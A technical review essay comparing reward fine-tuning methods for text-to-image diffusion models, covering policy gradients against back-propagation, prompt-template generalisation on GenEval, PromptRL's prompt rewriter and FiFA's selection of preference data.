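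$$\nabla_\mu\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla r(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\big]$$

Back-propagation averages the middle expression over pictures, and a policy gradient averages the right-hand one. With unlimited pictures, both would move the model in the same direction.

Back-propagation and policy gradients behave very differently when the number of training pictures is limited. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of each picture, made up of 16,384 numbers. Back-propagation calculates how changing each of those numbers would affect the reward, so it quickly finds a faint pattern of noise that raises the score. A policy gradient gets only one score per picture and has to find the pattern by comparing random variations. Access to gradients may therefore change how soon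 a generator finds a flaw in the reward model, without changing which flaws raise the score.

*ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) compared policy gradient with back-propagation, using the same reward, starting weights, data and training budget. Each method trained a fast generator to imitate a slow one, with the similarity of their finished pictures as the reward. The policy gradient did better on everyday scenes, with FIDs of 27.4 and 26.4 under two different rewards, against 31.8 and 29.6 for back-propagation. It also did better on small ImageNet pictures, but by margins closer to the variation between runs. These results support Zhang and colleagues, but the back-propagation runs also used deterministic sampling and cut the gradient off before the earliest steps. The policy gradient's pictures also developed artefacts when training continued past the planned budget.

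Zhang and colleagues also compared models that had been optimised to very different degrees. ReFL raised the reward on DiffusionDB by two-thirds more than the policy gradient did. An earlier ReFL checkpoint, saved when the model scored 0.845, might have looked much better, but the human comparison did not include one.

Another explanation is that ReFL and DRaFT train only late steps of the denoising process. In these runs, ReFL sent its gradient through one of the last ten of 40 steps, and DRaFT trained only the last of 50. Late steps determine texture and fine detail, which is where the noise appeared. The policy gradient method trained on steps from the whole process.

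Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, tested this idea at Tencent. They trained three models with the reward's gradient, one on only the early, noisy quarter of the denoising process, one on only the last quarter, and one on all of it. For each of 200 prompts, annotators compared the three models' pictures and marked the worst if it was over-saturated, too smooth or short of detail. Training on only the last quarter produced clearly more of these faults. All three models had access to the gradient, so access alone cannot explain the difference.

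Shen and colleagues also ran a newer comparison on shared prompts, and the policy gradient did not win it. They trained FLUX.1 dev on HPDv2 prompts with HPSv2.1 as the reward, and trained annotators rated the pictures for 500 prompts:

| Model | Rated excellent overall | Rated excellent for realism |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| ReFL | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| DRaFT | 4.7% | 8.3% |
| DanceGRPO (policy gradient) | 3.7% | 5.3% |
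| SRPO (Shen and colleagues' method) | 29.4% | 38.9% |

All three existing methods finished below the untuned model overall, and DanceGRPO finished below DRaFT. SRPO did far better, and it uses the reward's gradient. It scores each picture twice, once with words such as "realistic photo" added to the prompt and once with words for an unwanted style, and trains on the difference, so biases that affect both scores equally cancel. This reward directly targets realism, which the annotators were judging, and that partly explains the size of SRPO's win. Even so, the result suggests that gradient access probably doesn't ruin the pictures by itself.

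### Removing the pre-training loss

DRaFT is a closer match for the policy gradient than ReFL is, because DRaFT and the policy gradient ended with almost the same ImageReward score on DiffusionDB, 0.818 and 0.845. Raters still preferred the policy gradient's pictures, and DRaFT's aesthetic score had fallen below the original model's. However, DRaFT ran without anchor data, as designed, and trained only a small set of added weights. ReFL used anchor data and still produced noise, but at a much higher reward. So neither comparison isolates the effect of the gradients.

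Zhang and colleagues tested how much the anchor data mattered for their method. They trained with and without the pre-training loss for the same number of iterations and generated pictures from the same random seeds. Without the loss, the pictures were grainier and less realistic.

The policy gradient result is the study's clearest evidence against relying on prompts alone. The policy gradient does not use the reward's gradients, and the loss was the only intended change, yet some of the same kind of damage appeared. The evidence is a handful of sample pictures without scores, so it does not show how common the damage was or how reward changed. One sample is a portrait of a "PR person", a prompt from the skin-tone tests rather than a typical DiffusionDB prompt.

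The run never used most of the 12 million anchor pictures, because 1,000 iterations at 2,048 pictures each would use only about two million.

### A million prompts from one template

A separate experiment on composition used over a million prompts, but with much less variety. Zhang and colleagues listed 532 everyday objects, set 82 aside for testing, and joined every pair of the remaining 450, in both orders, with each of five phrases: "and", "next to", "near", "on side of" and "beside". This gave 450 × 449 × 5 = 1,010,250 prompts, such as "an apple next to an avocado".

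The reward was an object detector's average confidence that the named objects were in the picture. It did not depend on where the objects were, so prompts naming the same two objects were equivalent, whichever of the five phrases they used and whichever object came first. The million prompts therefore amounted to about 101,000 pairs, all made from 450 nouns, and a model could get the maximum reward on every one without learning anything about position.

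Zhang and colleagues then tested 300 prompts with objects from training and 300 with the objects they had set aside:

| Method | Seen objects | Gain | Unseen objects | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.094 | – | 0.102 | – |
| RAFT | 0.092 | −0.002 | 0.094 | −0.008 |
| Reward-weighted | 0.152 | 0.058 | 0.136 | 0.034 |
| Policy gradient | 0.221 | 0.127 | 0.231 | 0.129 |

The policy gradient improved as much on the unseen objects as on the seen ones, so there is no sign of a generalisation gap. Reward weighting shows a small gap on the same data, but with 300 prompts per set, the gap may be due to chance.

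This was an easy form of generalisation, because the test changed only the nouns in the prompt template. The original model had already learned to draw the withheld objects in pre-training, and it drew them slightly better than the training objects. The list also contains near-duplicates, such as "couch" and "sofa" or "tv" and "television", so some withheld objects may have closely matched objects used in training. The tendency to include both named objects carried over to the new nouns, but the test did not cover prompts that name three objects or ask for one object on top of another. Even after training, the detector's average confidence was only about 0.23, so the model often still failed to draw both objects clearly.

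### Training on three rewards at once

The study's remaining reward measures variety, which T, U and V do not measure. For each prompt about a person, the model draws 16 pictures, and a classifier sorts them into four skin-tone groups. The imbalance score is the distance between the four groups' shares and equal shares. It is zero for an even split and 0.87 if every picture falls into one group. The reward is the negative of this score. The prompts were automatic captions of Pinterest pictures of people, excluding captions that mentioned race or ethnicity.

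Zhang and colleagues trained one model on each of the three rewards and another on all three together, and averaged each measure over several test sets:

| Model | ImageReward | Object detection | Skin-tone imbalance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.273 | 0.098 | 0.567 |
| Trained on ImageReward | 0.783 | 0.114 | 0.659 |
| Trained on composition | 0.304 | 0.226 | 0.575 |
| Trained on skin tone | 0.093 | 0.076 | 0.479 |
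| Trained on all three | 0.701 | 0.182 | 0.499 |

Training on ImageReward alone made skin tones less varied, raising the imbalance from 0.567 to 0.659, even with 1.5 million user prompts and anchor data. Variety across prompts evidently did not preserve variety among the images for a single prompt, since a model can draw a different subject for every prompt and still give every dentist the same skin tone.

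The joint model improved on all three measures. Zhang and colleagues report that it kept over 80% of the specialised models' performance, based on final scores. It achieved 84% of the specialised models' gain over the original model in ImageReward, 66% in object detection and 77% in skin-tone balance.

Joint training also changed the data. Each reward came with its own prompts, so in every iteration the joint model generated images from user prompts, pairs of objects and captions about people. Zhang and colleagues did not train on all three prompt sets with ImageReward alone, which would have separated the effect of the prompts from that of the rewards. This would probably not have restored the balance of skin tones, because ImageReward doesn't reward balance on any prompt.

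Other researchers disagree about how far extra rewards prevent hacking. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) recommends them after finding that a KL penalty mostly slows hacking. Models trained with and without the penalty showed similar faults once they reached similar rewards. Tighkhorshid and colleagues found that combining several image encoders in the reward helped but did not remove the problem. Shen and colleagues argue that a reward model biased towards dark pictures can offset one biased towards saturated pictures, but that the result is a compromise that corrects neither bias. The case for rewarding skin-tone balance is stronger, because ImageReward does not measure it at all.

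### Why batch normalisation worked here

Deng and colleagues argued that DDPO failed on 100,000 prompts because it had to use one average reward for the whole batch. Zhang and colleagues also used a single average, by choice, on a much larger prompt set, and their reward rose steadily, so a shared average does not always make training unstable.

Batch size may be part of the reason. If a share $s$ of the variation in reward comes from differences between easy and hard prompts, a shared average needs roughly $1/(1-s)$ times as many pictures as separate averages for each prompt to give an equally accurate update. Zhang and colleagues used 2,048 pictures per iteration, four times DDPO's 512, which would make up for an $s$ of up to 75%. Neither team reports $s$ for its prompts and reward model.

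If the training run drew 16 pictures per prompt, this would have helped only if it also subtracted each prompt's average reward. Otherwise, an easy prompt would raise the probability of all 16 of its pictures together, and the total noise in the batch would be about the same as with 2,048 separate prompts.

Deng and colleagues credit the pre-training loss with stabilising Zhang and colleagues' training. It may well have helped, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because removing it led to grainy pictures rather than the irrelevant or meaningless ones that DDPO produced.

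Whether normalising over the whole batch is appropriate also depends on the reward. Tighkhorshid and colleagues normalise this way too, and argue that it is justified because their reward compares each picture with its own target, so a high score means a close match rather than an easy prompt. A high ImageReward score may instead reflect an easy prompt. *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (2024) compares normalisation schemes for very fast generators and reports that averages taken for each prompt at each denoising step worked better than either a single shared average or separate averages for each prompt.

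A direct test, which neither team ran, would be to run Zhang and colleagues' method with 512 pictures per iteration and DDPO with 2,048, each with and without the pre-training loss.

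## Testing trained models on reworded prompts

Zhang and colleagues built their million composition prompts from one template and tested on prompts from the same template, so a model could do well while depending on the familiar sentence pattern. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (February 2026) checked for this in *PromptRL* by having a language model reword a benchmark's prompts. Two fine-tuned generators lost about half their advantage over an untuned model, though both stayed well ahead of it. This is good evidence that training on templated prompts makes a generator depend on their wording. The size of the effect is less certain, because rewording a prompt can change more than its style. As a remedy, Wang and colleagues reworded prompts during training. This made learning more efficient, but there is less evidence that it removed the dependence on wording.

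### The benchmark and its training prompts

The benchmark was *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), which fills six templates with the names of 80 everyday objects, 11 colours, three numbers and four positions to make 553 test prompts. Every prompt begins "a photo of". The six tasks are to generate one object, two objects, two to four of the same object, an object in a given colour, two objects in a given arrangement, and two objects each in a given colour.

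An object detector finds the objects in each picture and compares their positions, and a second network classifies their colours. A picture passes only if it meets every requirement in the prompt, and the overall score is the average pass rate across the six tasks. The pass-or-fail results agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 88% of the time.

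Flow-GRPO's training prompts were made from the same templates, with the GenEval detector as the reward. A public model trained with DiffusionNFT, the online method behind Lens, used the same prompts and added four other rewards. Zhang and Liu (2026) counted the contents of the training file in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, and the last column is calculated from their counts.

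| Task | Lines in the file | Distinct prompts | Lines per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 20,588 | 20,588 | 1 |
| Counting | 14,706 | 160 | 92 |
| Two objects with a colour each | 8,824 | 8,824 | 1 |
| One object with a colour | 2,941 | 686 | 4.3 |
| Two objects | 2,941 | 2,941 | 1 |
| One object | 0 | 0 | – |
| Total | 50,000 | 33,199 | 1.5 |

None of the 553 test prompts is in the file. The counting template allows only 240 prompts (80 objects times three numbers), so the file seems to contain all 160 that the test doesn't use.

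Flow-GRPO generalises very well within these templates. Zhang and Liu scored it with a stricter rule that also fails pictures with extra objects. Its success rate on unseen counting prompts rose from 0.55 to 0.94, although it had trained on only 160 counting prompts. On single objects, which were not a separate task in training, the rate rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

Zhang and Liu also trained a model on position prompts, using 60 of the 80 objects. After 78,000 pictures, it succeeded 53% of the time both on prompts it had trained on and on new prompts about the same objects, though there were only nine of these new prompts. The success rate rose from 14% to 38% when one object had been withheld from training, and from 17% to 40% when both had. So the model had not memorised specific prompts, but it did better with objects it had trained on.

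In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) kept the template's wording but changed the content further. On 258 harder combinations of familiar objects, Flow-GRPO raised the share of correct pictures from 27.2% to 54.6%. On 140 prompts about objects that the reward's detector cannot recognise, the share rose from 67.1% to 92.8%. The gain was about as large on new objects as on familiar ones, though the prompts in the two sets also describe different kinds of picture.

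### The paraphrase test

Wang and colleagues instead tried to change the wording of the GenEval test prompts while keeping the content. They had the language model Qwen-2.5-VL paraphrase the prompts, then scored three generators on both versions. The gains and the last column are calculated from their scores.

| Model | Original wording | Reworded | Gain over SD3, original | Gain over SD3, reworded | Share of gain surviving |
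|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3 (untuned) | 0.58 | 0.63 | – | – | – |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 53% |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 47% |

Rewording the test prompts raised the untuned model's score by 5 points and lowered the scores of both tuned models by 11. The tuned models had not seen the original test prompts either, so an ordinary test on unseen prompts would not have revealed this generalisation gap.

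The share of each tuned model's gain that remains on reworded prompts depends on the baseline. Wang and colleagues call their untuned model SD3, but both tuned models started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which Zhang and Liu scored at 0.64 under GenEval's official rule. If rewording also raised that score by 5 points, Flow-GRPO would keep 43% of its gain and DiffusionNFT would keep 33%.

On either baseline, the tuned models are still clearly better than the untuned one on reworded prompts. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models "memorize superficial linguistic features rather than understanding underlying visual concepts". This overstates the result, because a model that had learned only the phrasing would have lost the whole gain. Bhatnagar's results also show improvement on objects the reward never covered. More likely, the generator learned to place, count and colour objects,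 and the template's wording became part of what triggers this skill.

Rewording the prompts reduced the gain from fine-tuning less for other rewards than for GenEval. Flow-GRPO's text accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.86 with reworded prompts, while the untuned model's rose from 0.48 to 0.53, so 80% of the gain remained. For PickScore, 77% remained. The number of prompts doesn't explain why text rendering held up better than GenEval, since Flow-GRPO's text model was trained on only 19,653 prompts. Perhaps the quoted text matters most in these prompts, and a good paraphrase doesn't change it.

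### What a rewrite changes besides style

A paraphrase of "a photo of a dog right of a tie" has to mention the same two objects in the same arrangement, but a language model will often add details, such as where each object stands or what is in the background. Wang and colleagues call this process prompt enhancement, and developers normally use it to get better pictures.

In the same paper, Wang and colleagues trained a rewriter to improve another generator's pictures, and it raised SD3's GenEval score from 0.58 to 0.77. A rewriter trained for SD3 itself raised the score to 0.83. SD3's weights stayed the same, so the rewrites must have given it more usable instructions. The much smaller 5-point improvement from the untrained rewriter in the paraphrase test may have a similar cause.

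Rewrites can also lose information, which would hurt a good model more than a poor one. Suppose one rewrite in ten drops a colour or changes a count, so that no picture made from it can pass. A model that otherwise scores 0.92 would then score 0.83, and this drop would account for most of Flow-GRPO's loss. The untuned model would need to score 0.70 on the remaining rewrites to reach 0.63 overall, which is possible if those rewrites help it more than the original prompts do. Wang and colleagues say the rewrites preserve the meaning, but they do not report an error rate.

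The detector may also account for some of the loss. Ghosh and colleagues found that it has trouble with overlapping objects of the same kind and with simple artistic styles such as clip art. Zhang and Liu describe Flow-GRPO's typical image for a position prompt as two separate objects on a plain background, which is easy to check. If a longer prompt leads to a busier scene, the detector may miss objects that a person would see.

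Bhatnagar found a related bias using a different detector and human labels. Of the pictures that people labelled correct, the detector-based judge passed 89.7% of Flow-GRPO's but only 78.9% of those selected from the untuned model's output. Part of Flow-GRPO's measured advantage may come from a drawing style that such judges recognise easily. If the model lost that style on reworded prompts, its score would fall even if people found the pictures just as accurate.

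A lower score after prompts are reworded is not enough to show that reward training caused a model to overfit. In Wang and colleagues' image-editing experiment, FLUX.1-Kontext fell from 1.19 to 1.01 on an editing reward when an untrained language model rewrote its instructions, even though the editing model had not yet undergone any of their reward fine-tuning.

A cleaner test would make small, fixed changes to the wording, such as replacing "a photo of three dogs" with "a picture showing three dogs", and have people judge the results. Dependence on wording is still the most likely main cause, because untuned SD3 received the same kind of rewrites and improved.

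### Training the generator and a rewriter together

Wang and colleagues' remedy adds a language model to the training loop. In their main experiments, the generator was FLUX.1-dev, with 12 billion parameters, and the rewriter was a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5-VL. For each training prompt $p_0$, the method works as follows:

1. It prepares a group of eight prompts. Two keep the original wording, and the language model writes the other six.
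2. The generator draws one picture from each prompt, starting from different random noise each time.
3. The reward model scores the eight pictures. The language model also gets a reward for putting its rewrite in the required format.
4. Normalising the rewards within the group gives each picture's advantage, $A_i$.
5. It updates the generator on all eight pictures, and the language model on the six rewrites.

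With $m$ original prompts in a group of $n$, the directions of the two updates are

$$\text{generator:}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i\,\nabla \log p_\theta(x_i \mid p_i), \qquad \text{rewriter:}\quad \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} A_i\,\nabla \log \pi(p_i \mid p_0)$$

where $\pi$ is the rewriter's probability of producing a given wording. The two models share rewards, but no gradient passes from one to the other.

The language model that rewrites the prompts learns to prefer wordings that lead to high scores. This should discourage it from dropping the original prompt's requirements, as long as the reward still depends on whether the image meets them. But the reward does not favour variety, so if one style of rewrite works best, training pushes the language model to use it every time. The generator may then get fewer kinds of wording as training continues. A KL penalty on the language model limits this.

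Comparing pictures made from different wordings in one group also brings back a version of the problem DDPO had on 100,000 prompts. A picture can score above average only because its wording was easier to follow.

### How many prompts to leave alone

Wang and colleagues varied the number of original prompts in each group of eight. They then tested the generators on GenEval's own wording, without the rewriter.

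| Original prompts per group | Position score | Overall GenEval score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

With no original prompts, the generator trained only on rewrites and was then tested on the template wording, which is roughly the reverse of the paraphrase test. Untuned FLUX.1-dev scores 0.66 on GenEval according to an earlier report, so training on rewrites alone raised the score by 0.17, about 60% of the gain with two originals. The generator therefore remained sensitive to wording even after training on reworded prompts.

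Keeping one original prompt was worse than keeping none. Wang and colleagues argue that the language model soon finds wordings that suit the generator better, so the single original keeps scoring below the group's average and its advantage is always negative. Training then repeatedly makes the pictures drawn from it less probable, without showing the generator what a better one would look like. With two originals, they argue, the pictures are compared with each other, which gives a more useful signal.

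This may be right about the single original, but it does not fully explain why two are so much better. The method compares each picture's score with the average of all eight. Suppose the rewrites all score 1.0. A single original that scores 0.6 is then 0.35 below the average of 0.95. Two originals that score 0.5 and 0.7 are 0.4 and 0.2 below an average of 0.9. The better of the two gets a smaller penalty, but both still have negative advantages.

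Most of the difference between one original and two comes from the position task, where the score rises from 0.37 to 0.93. The result could vary a lot from run to run because it depends so heavily on one task, and Wang and colleagues give only one score per setting. The safest conclusion is that a generator needs some training on the wording its users will type. Two originals in eight were enough here, and four gave no further improvement.

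### Twice as many pictures with ordinary training

Rewording might help only because ordinary training was too short. To check this, Wang and colleagues trained a generator without a rewriter on twice as many pictures and compared its scores with those of their full system, which also uses the rewriter at test time. The middle row below comes from another of their experiments and gives results for the jointly trained generator on the original wording.

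| Training and test | Pictures used in training | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original wording | 2× | 0.93 | 0.93 | 23.85 |
| Joint training, original wording | 1× | 0.94 | 0.97 | 24.01 |
| Joint training, with the rewriter | 1× | 0.97 | 0.98 | 24.05 |

The full system scores better than ordinary training on all three measures. On GenEval, however, 3 points of its 4-point lead come from using the rewriter at test time. Without the rewriter, the two generators score almost the same, and the benefit of joint training is that it needed half as many images. On text rendering, most of the lead remains without the rewriter.

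The joint run for GenEval used about 200,000 pictures, or 25,000 groups of eight. This is only half a pass through the 50,000-line training file, so few prompts appeared more than once, apart from the counting prompts. Doubling the training without a rewriter mostly adds new combinations of objects in the same sentence patterns, while the rewriter expresses the same combinations in new patterns. A count of distinct prompts would not measure this second kind of diversity.

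The number of pictures also doesn't include the computation used to run and train the language model. That model is a quarter of the generator's size, so total computation probably falls by somewhat less than half.

### Wider exploration and less dependence on phrasing

A plain-language summary of *PromptRL* claims that rewording prompts gives the generator more varied pictures to learn from and makes it less sensitive to phrasing. The first benefit concerns how fast the reward rises, and the second concerns how well the gain carries over to other wordings.

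One reason to explore more widely is that a modern generator's pictures of the same prompt are very similar. On several examples, Wang and colleagues measured a similarity between such pictures of 0.58 to 0.72 for Stable Diffusion v1.5, but 0.92 or 0.93 for FLUX.1-dev. The model learns little from comparing such similar pictures, as with DanceGRPO's shared starting noise. Rewriting the prompts lowered FLUX.1-dev's similarity to 0.84 or 0.85.

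The training results fit this account. Joint training matched ordinary training's final GenEval score with about half as many pictures, and the generator kept its lead on text without the rewriter. But these results do not establish that variety made learning more efficient, because the rewriter also makes prompts easier, which gives the generator more successful pictures to learn from. If a prompt succeeds 5% of the time, a group of eight pictures contains no success 66% of the time. If it succeeds 30% of the time, that figure falls to 6%.

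Zhang and Liu's analysis suggests why this could matter most for position prompts. GenEval's training reward gives partial credit for drawing the right objects, but none for getting closer to the right arrangement. If no picture in a group is correctly arranged, the generator can learn from that group to draw both objects, but not where to put them. Training with rewrites that vary the wording without raising the success rate could separate the effect of variety from that of easier prompts. A comparison with a frozen language model as the rewriter would also show how much joint training adds. Wang and colleagues call synonym swaps and rule-based paraphrases inadequate, but their ablations include neither these nor a frozen rewriter.

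The evidence for less dependence on phrasing is weaker. The paraphrase test covers Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT, but Wang and colleagues do not report it for their own generator. In the nearest result, replacing the generator's rewriter with another language model, Qwen-3, lowered the GenEval score from 0.97 to 0.88. They take this as a sign that the generator had partly specialised in the original rewriter's style of wording.

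The generator scored 0.94 on the original wording and 6 points lower on Qwen-3's rewrites, compared with a drop of 11 points for Flow-GRPO. The smaller drop may be a real improvement, but the two tests used different generators and different rewriters. The ordinary FLUX.1-dev run that scored 0.93 would be a much better comparison if both generators received the same unfamiliar rewrites.

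## Selecting half a percent of a preference dataset

In *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024) used their FiFA method to choose 5,000 preference pairs from about 850,000, then fine-tuned two generators on them. Reward models and human raters both preferred the results to those from the full dataset. This is good evidence that clear labels matter more than the number of pairs. It is weaker evidence about variety, which added little by itself. It also doesn't show that developers need only a few labels, because the reward model that chose the 5,000 pairs was trained on more than half a million.

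### Training on stored pairs

Yang and colleagues trained with Diffusion-DPO, which replaces the intractable probabilities in the DPO loss with denoising errors. Write $e_\theta(x)$ for the squared error of the model in training on a noisy version of picture $x$, and $e_{\text{pre}}(x)$ for the original model's error on the same noisy picture. The loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\Big(-B\big[\,e_\theta(x^+) - e_{\text{pre}}(x^+) - e_\theta(x^-) + e_{\text{pre}}(x^-)\,\big]\Big)$$

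where $B$ combines $\beta$ with the number of denoising steps. The loss falls when the model becomes better than the original at denoising the preferred picture, or worse at denoising the rejected one. A wrong label therefore pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction. At the start of training the two models are identical and the bracket is zero, so the loss gives clear and doubtful pairs the same weight.

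The main dataset was Pick-a-Pic v2. Its pairs come from a web app where people typed prompts and saw two pictures at a time. They chose one or called a tie, according to Stability AI's *Pick-a-Pic* announcement. *Learning from Noisy Preferences* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 58,960 prompts, or about 14 pairs per prompt excluding ties.

Many of these labels are noisy because the user gives a single verdict on pictures that may differ in several ways, such as one having better lighting and the other the right number of objects. Liu and colleagues ran five automatic scorers over the pairs, and all five agreed with the user on only 21%. The other 79% are not necessarily mislabelled, because five independent judges who each agreed with the user 73% of the time would also all agree with the user on only 21% of pairs.

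### The selection score

Yang and colleagues gave every pair a score and kept the 5,000 highest:

$$s = m + \alpha\, q(c) + \gamma \log d(c)$$

The margin $m$ is the absolute difference between the two pictures' PickScores. The quality $q$ is a language model's rating of the prompt out of 10, which is higher for clear prompts of moderate difficulty and zero for sexual or otherwise unsafe ones. The distance $d$ is between the prompt's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and its nearest neighbours among all the prompts. Both weights were 0.5, and each prompt could supply at most five pairs unless the selection would otherwise fall short.

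The argument for choosing pairs with a large margin is that their labels are less noisy. In a side experiment, Yang and colleagues converted PickScore differences into probabilities by dividing them by 0.01 and applying $\sigma$. This gives the higher-scoring picture a 99% chance of winning when the difference is 0.05, and a 62% chance when it is 0.005. If a label is right with probability $p$, right and wrong labels partly cancel, and the average effect on the model is proportional to $2p - 1$. The number of pairs needed to reach a given signal-to-noise ratio is then proportional to $1/(2p-1)^2$, which is roughly 16 times as many at 62% as at 99%. Most pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2 have small margins.

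The three pairs below are invented. The printed formula adds margins of less than about 0.1 to ratings out of 10, so the margin would have almost no influence. The paper's code presumably rescales the margin, so this example multiplies margins by 100.

| Invented prompt | Margin × 100 | Rating | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "beautiful woman, portrait, 8k" | 7.0 | 6 | 0.05 | 7.0 + 3.0 − 1.5 = 8.5 |
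| "a heron folded from newspaper in a flooded library" | 5.0 | 9 | 0.80 | 5.0 + 4.5 − 0.1 = 9.4 |
| "a lighthouse at dusk, oil painting" | 0.5 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.5 + 4.0 − 0.3 = 4.2 |

The portrait would come first on margin alone, but the full score puts the heron ahead. The heron's better rating and the many near-copies of the portrait prompt in the dataset contribute about equally to this change. The lighthouse stays last because its two pictures are almost tied.

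The distance term favours unusual prompts, which may not cover the subject matter evenly. Yang and colleagues measure distances once, against the whole dataset, because searching for the best combination of pairs would take too long. If a hundred users asked for nearly the same castle, all hundred prompts would score lower, and the selection might contain no castle.

The margin also doesn't depend on the human label. If PickScore gives a much higher score to the picture the user rejected, the pair ranks as highly as one on which they agree, although its label is more likely to be wrong. *OSPO* (2025) describes a filter that checks the direction of the preference. It drops a pair if the preferred picture matches the prompt poorly, or if the rejected picture passes every question about the prompt.

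### How margin alone changes the prompts

One failed picture has a large margin against every good picture for its prompt, so some prompts can supply many high-margin pairs. Yang and colleagues expected selecting by margin alone to favour certain families of prompts, and measured diversity in three ways. Word entropy is high when the prompts use many words about equally often. Singular-value entropy is high when the prompts' embeddings spread evenly over many directions. Semantic diversity is calculated from the average similarity between embeddings, and the paper treats a higher value as more diverse.

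| Selection | Word entropy | Singular-value entropy | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 8.05 | 7.47 | 0.56 |
| Margin only | 7.18 | 7.03 | 0.63 |
| Margin and distance, γ = 0.1 | 7.37 | 7.18 | 0.65 |
| Margin and distance, γ = 0.5 | 7.46 | 7.30 | 0.68 |
| Margin and distance, γ = 1 | 7.56 | 7.48 | 0.74 |

Selecting by margin lowered both entropies but raised semantic diversity, so it is unclear from these measures whether the prompts became narrower. A couple of thousand prompts will also contain fewer different words than 59,000, however they are picked, and Yang and colleagues give no figures for a random subset of the same size. The table is better evidence that the distance term works, since all three measures rise with $\gamma$. A clearer sign of a problem with margins is the average prompt rating, which fell from 6.81 in the full dataset to 5.71 with margin alone.

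Yang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for variety, borrowed from the design of experiments. Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of picture features, and let $\phi$ be the difference in features between the two pictures of a pair. The uncertainty of the estimated reward for a pair depends on

$$\phi^\top V^{-1} \phi, \qquad V = \sum_i \pi_i\, \phi_i \phi_i^\top$$

where $\pi_i$ is the share of the data that pair $i$ makes up. If no chosen pair differs in the number of objects, $V$ contains nothing about counting and the data cannot determine how much counting matters. Large margins help because they tend to mean longer vectors $\phi$. But the theorem concerns the fitting of a linear reward model, and the variety it calls for is in how the two pictures *differ*. Two thousand very different prompts could still supply pairs in which the sharper picture always wins.

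### Results with 5,000 pairs

The 5,000 pairs covered about 2,000 prompts and made up 0.59% of the dataset, slightly more than the "less than 0.5%" in the paper's abstract. All scores in the table were measured on test prompts and multiplied by 100.

| Model and data | GPU hours | PickScore, Pick-a-Pic | HPSv2, Pick-a-Pic | PickScore, PartiPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5, original | – | 20.82 | 26.26 | 21.43 |
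| 850,000 pairs | 56.2 | 21.19 | 26.37 | 21.68 |
| 5,000 selected pairs | 13.6 | 21.64 | 26.95 | 22.06 |
| SDXL, original | – | 22.23 | 26.85 | 22.56 |
| 850,000 pairs | 1,760.4 | 22.73 | 27.32 | 22.96 |
| 5,000 selected pairs | 18.3 | 22.76 | 27.42 | 22.97 |

For SDXL, the two models' reward scores are nearly tied, but human annotators preferred the model trained on selected pairs. Across 400 prompts with three annotators each, they chose it 54.8% of the time and the full-data model 37.0%. The abstract reports this gap as a 17% advantage, and with 1,200 votes it is too large to attribute to chance.

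Training on a thirtieth of the prompts did not visibly harm generalisation. With the full data, Stable Diffusion v1.5 gained 0.37 on Pick-a-Pic prompts and 68% as much on PartiPrompts, which come from a different source. With the selected pairs, it gained more on Pick-a-Pic, and its gain on PartiPrompts was 77% of that. For SDXL, the PartiPrompts gain was 80% of the Pick-a-Pic gain with the full data and 77% with the selected pairs. Yang and colleagues do not report scores on training prompts, so these figures don't measure the generalisation gap.

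The saving in GPU hours comes from shorter training and smaller batches. The SDXL run on the selected pairs made 100 updates with 128 pairs each, so it used each pair about 2.6 times. Yang and colleagues downloaded the full-data model, which had received 1,000 updates, and estimated its GPU hours from the speed of the first 20. Developers could also stop a full-data run early. For Stable Diffusion v1.5, the run on selected pairs used a learning rate ten times higher and batches a sixteenth of the size, so the two runs differed in more than the amount and quality of their data.

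### What diversity adds

The ablations are a fairer test, since they compare subsets of the data on Stable Diffusion v1.5. Training on random pairs gave worse results than training on the FiFA selection, so a small dataset was not an advantage in itself. Pairs with the lowest margins gave the worst results. Leaving the margin out of the score lowered the result far more than leaving out either of the other terms. Removing the tenth of the dataset with the largest margins before selection also lowered the result significantly.

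Choosing pairs for prompt diversity alone had no particular effect. Adding diversity and prompt quality to the margin improved PickScore slightly. In Yang and colleagues' pictures of raccoons in several artistic styles, the model trained with the diversity term followed "Vincent van Gogh" and "abstract cubism" better, but these are a few samples without scores.

Diversity mattered more in an appendix experiment with a repetitive dataset. Yang and colleagues kept only prompts that occurred more than 20 times or shared common keywords, then applied FiFA with different values of $\gamma$. The model did about as well as with the full set when FiFA included the distance term, but scored lower without it because it trained mostly on similar prompts. Selecting for variety therefore seems to help when the selection would otherwise contain many near-copies. Pick-a-Pic v2 is varied enough that the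 2,000 prompts behind the high-margin pairs were already nearly adequate.

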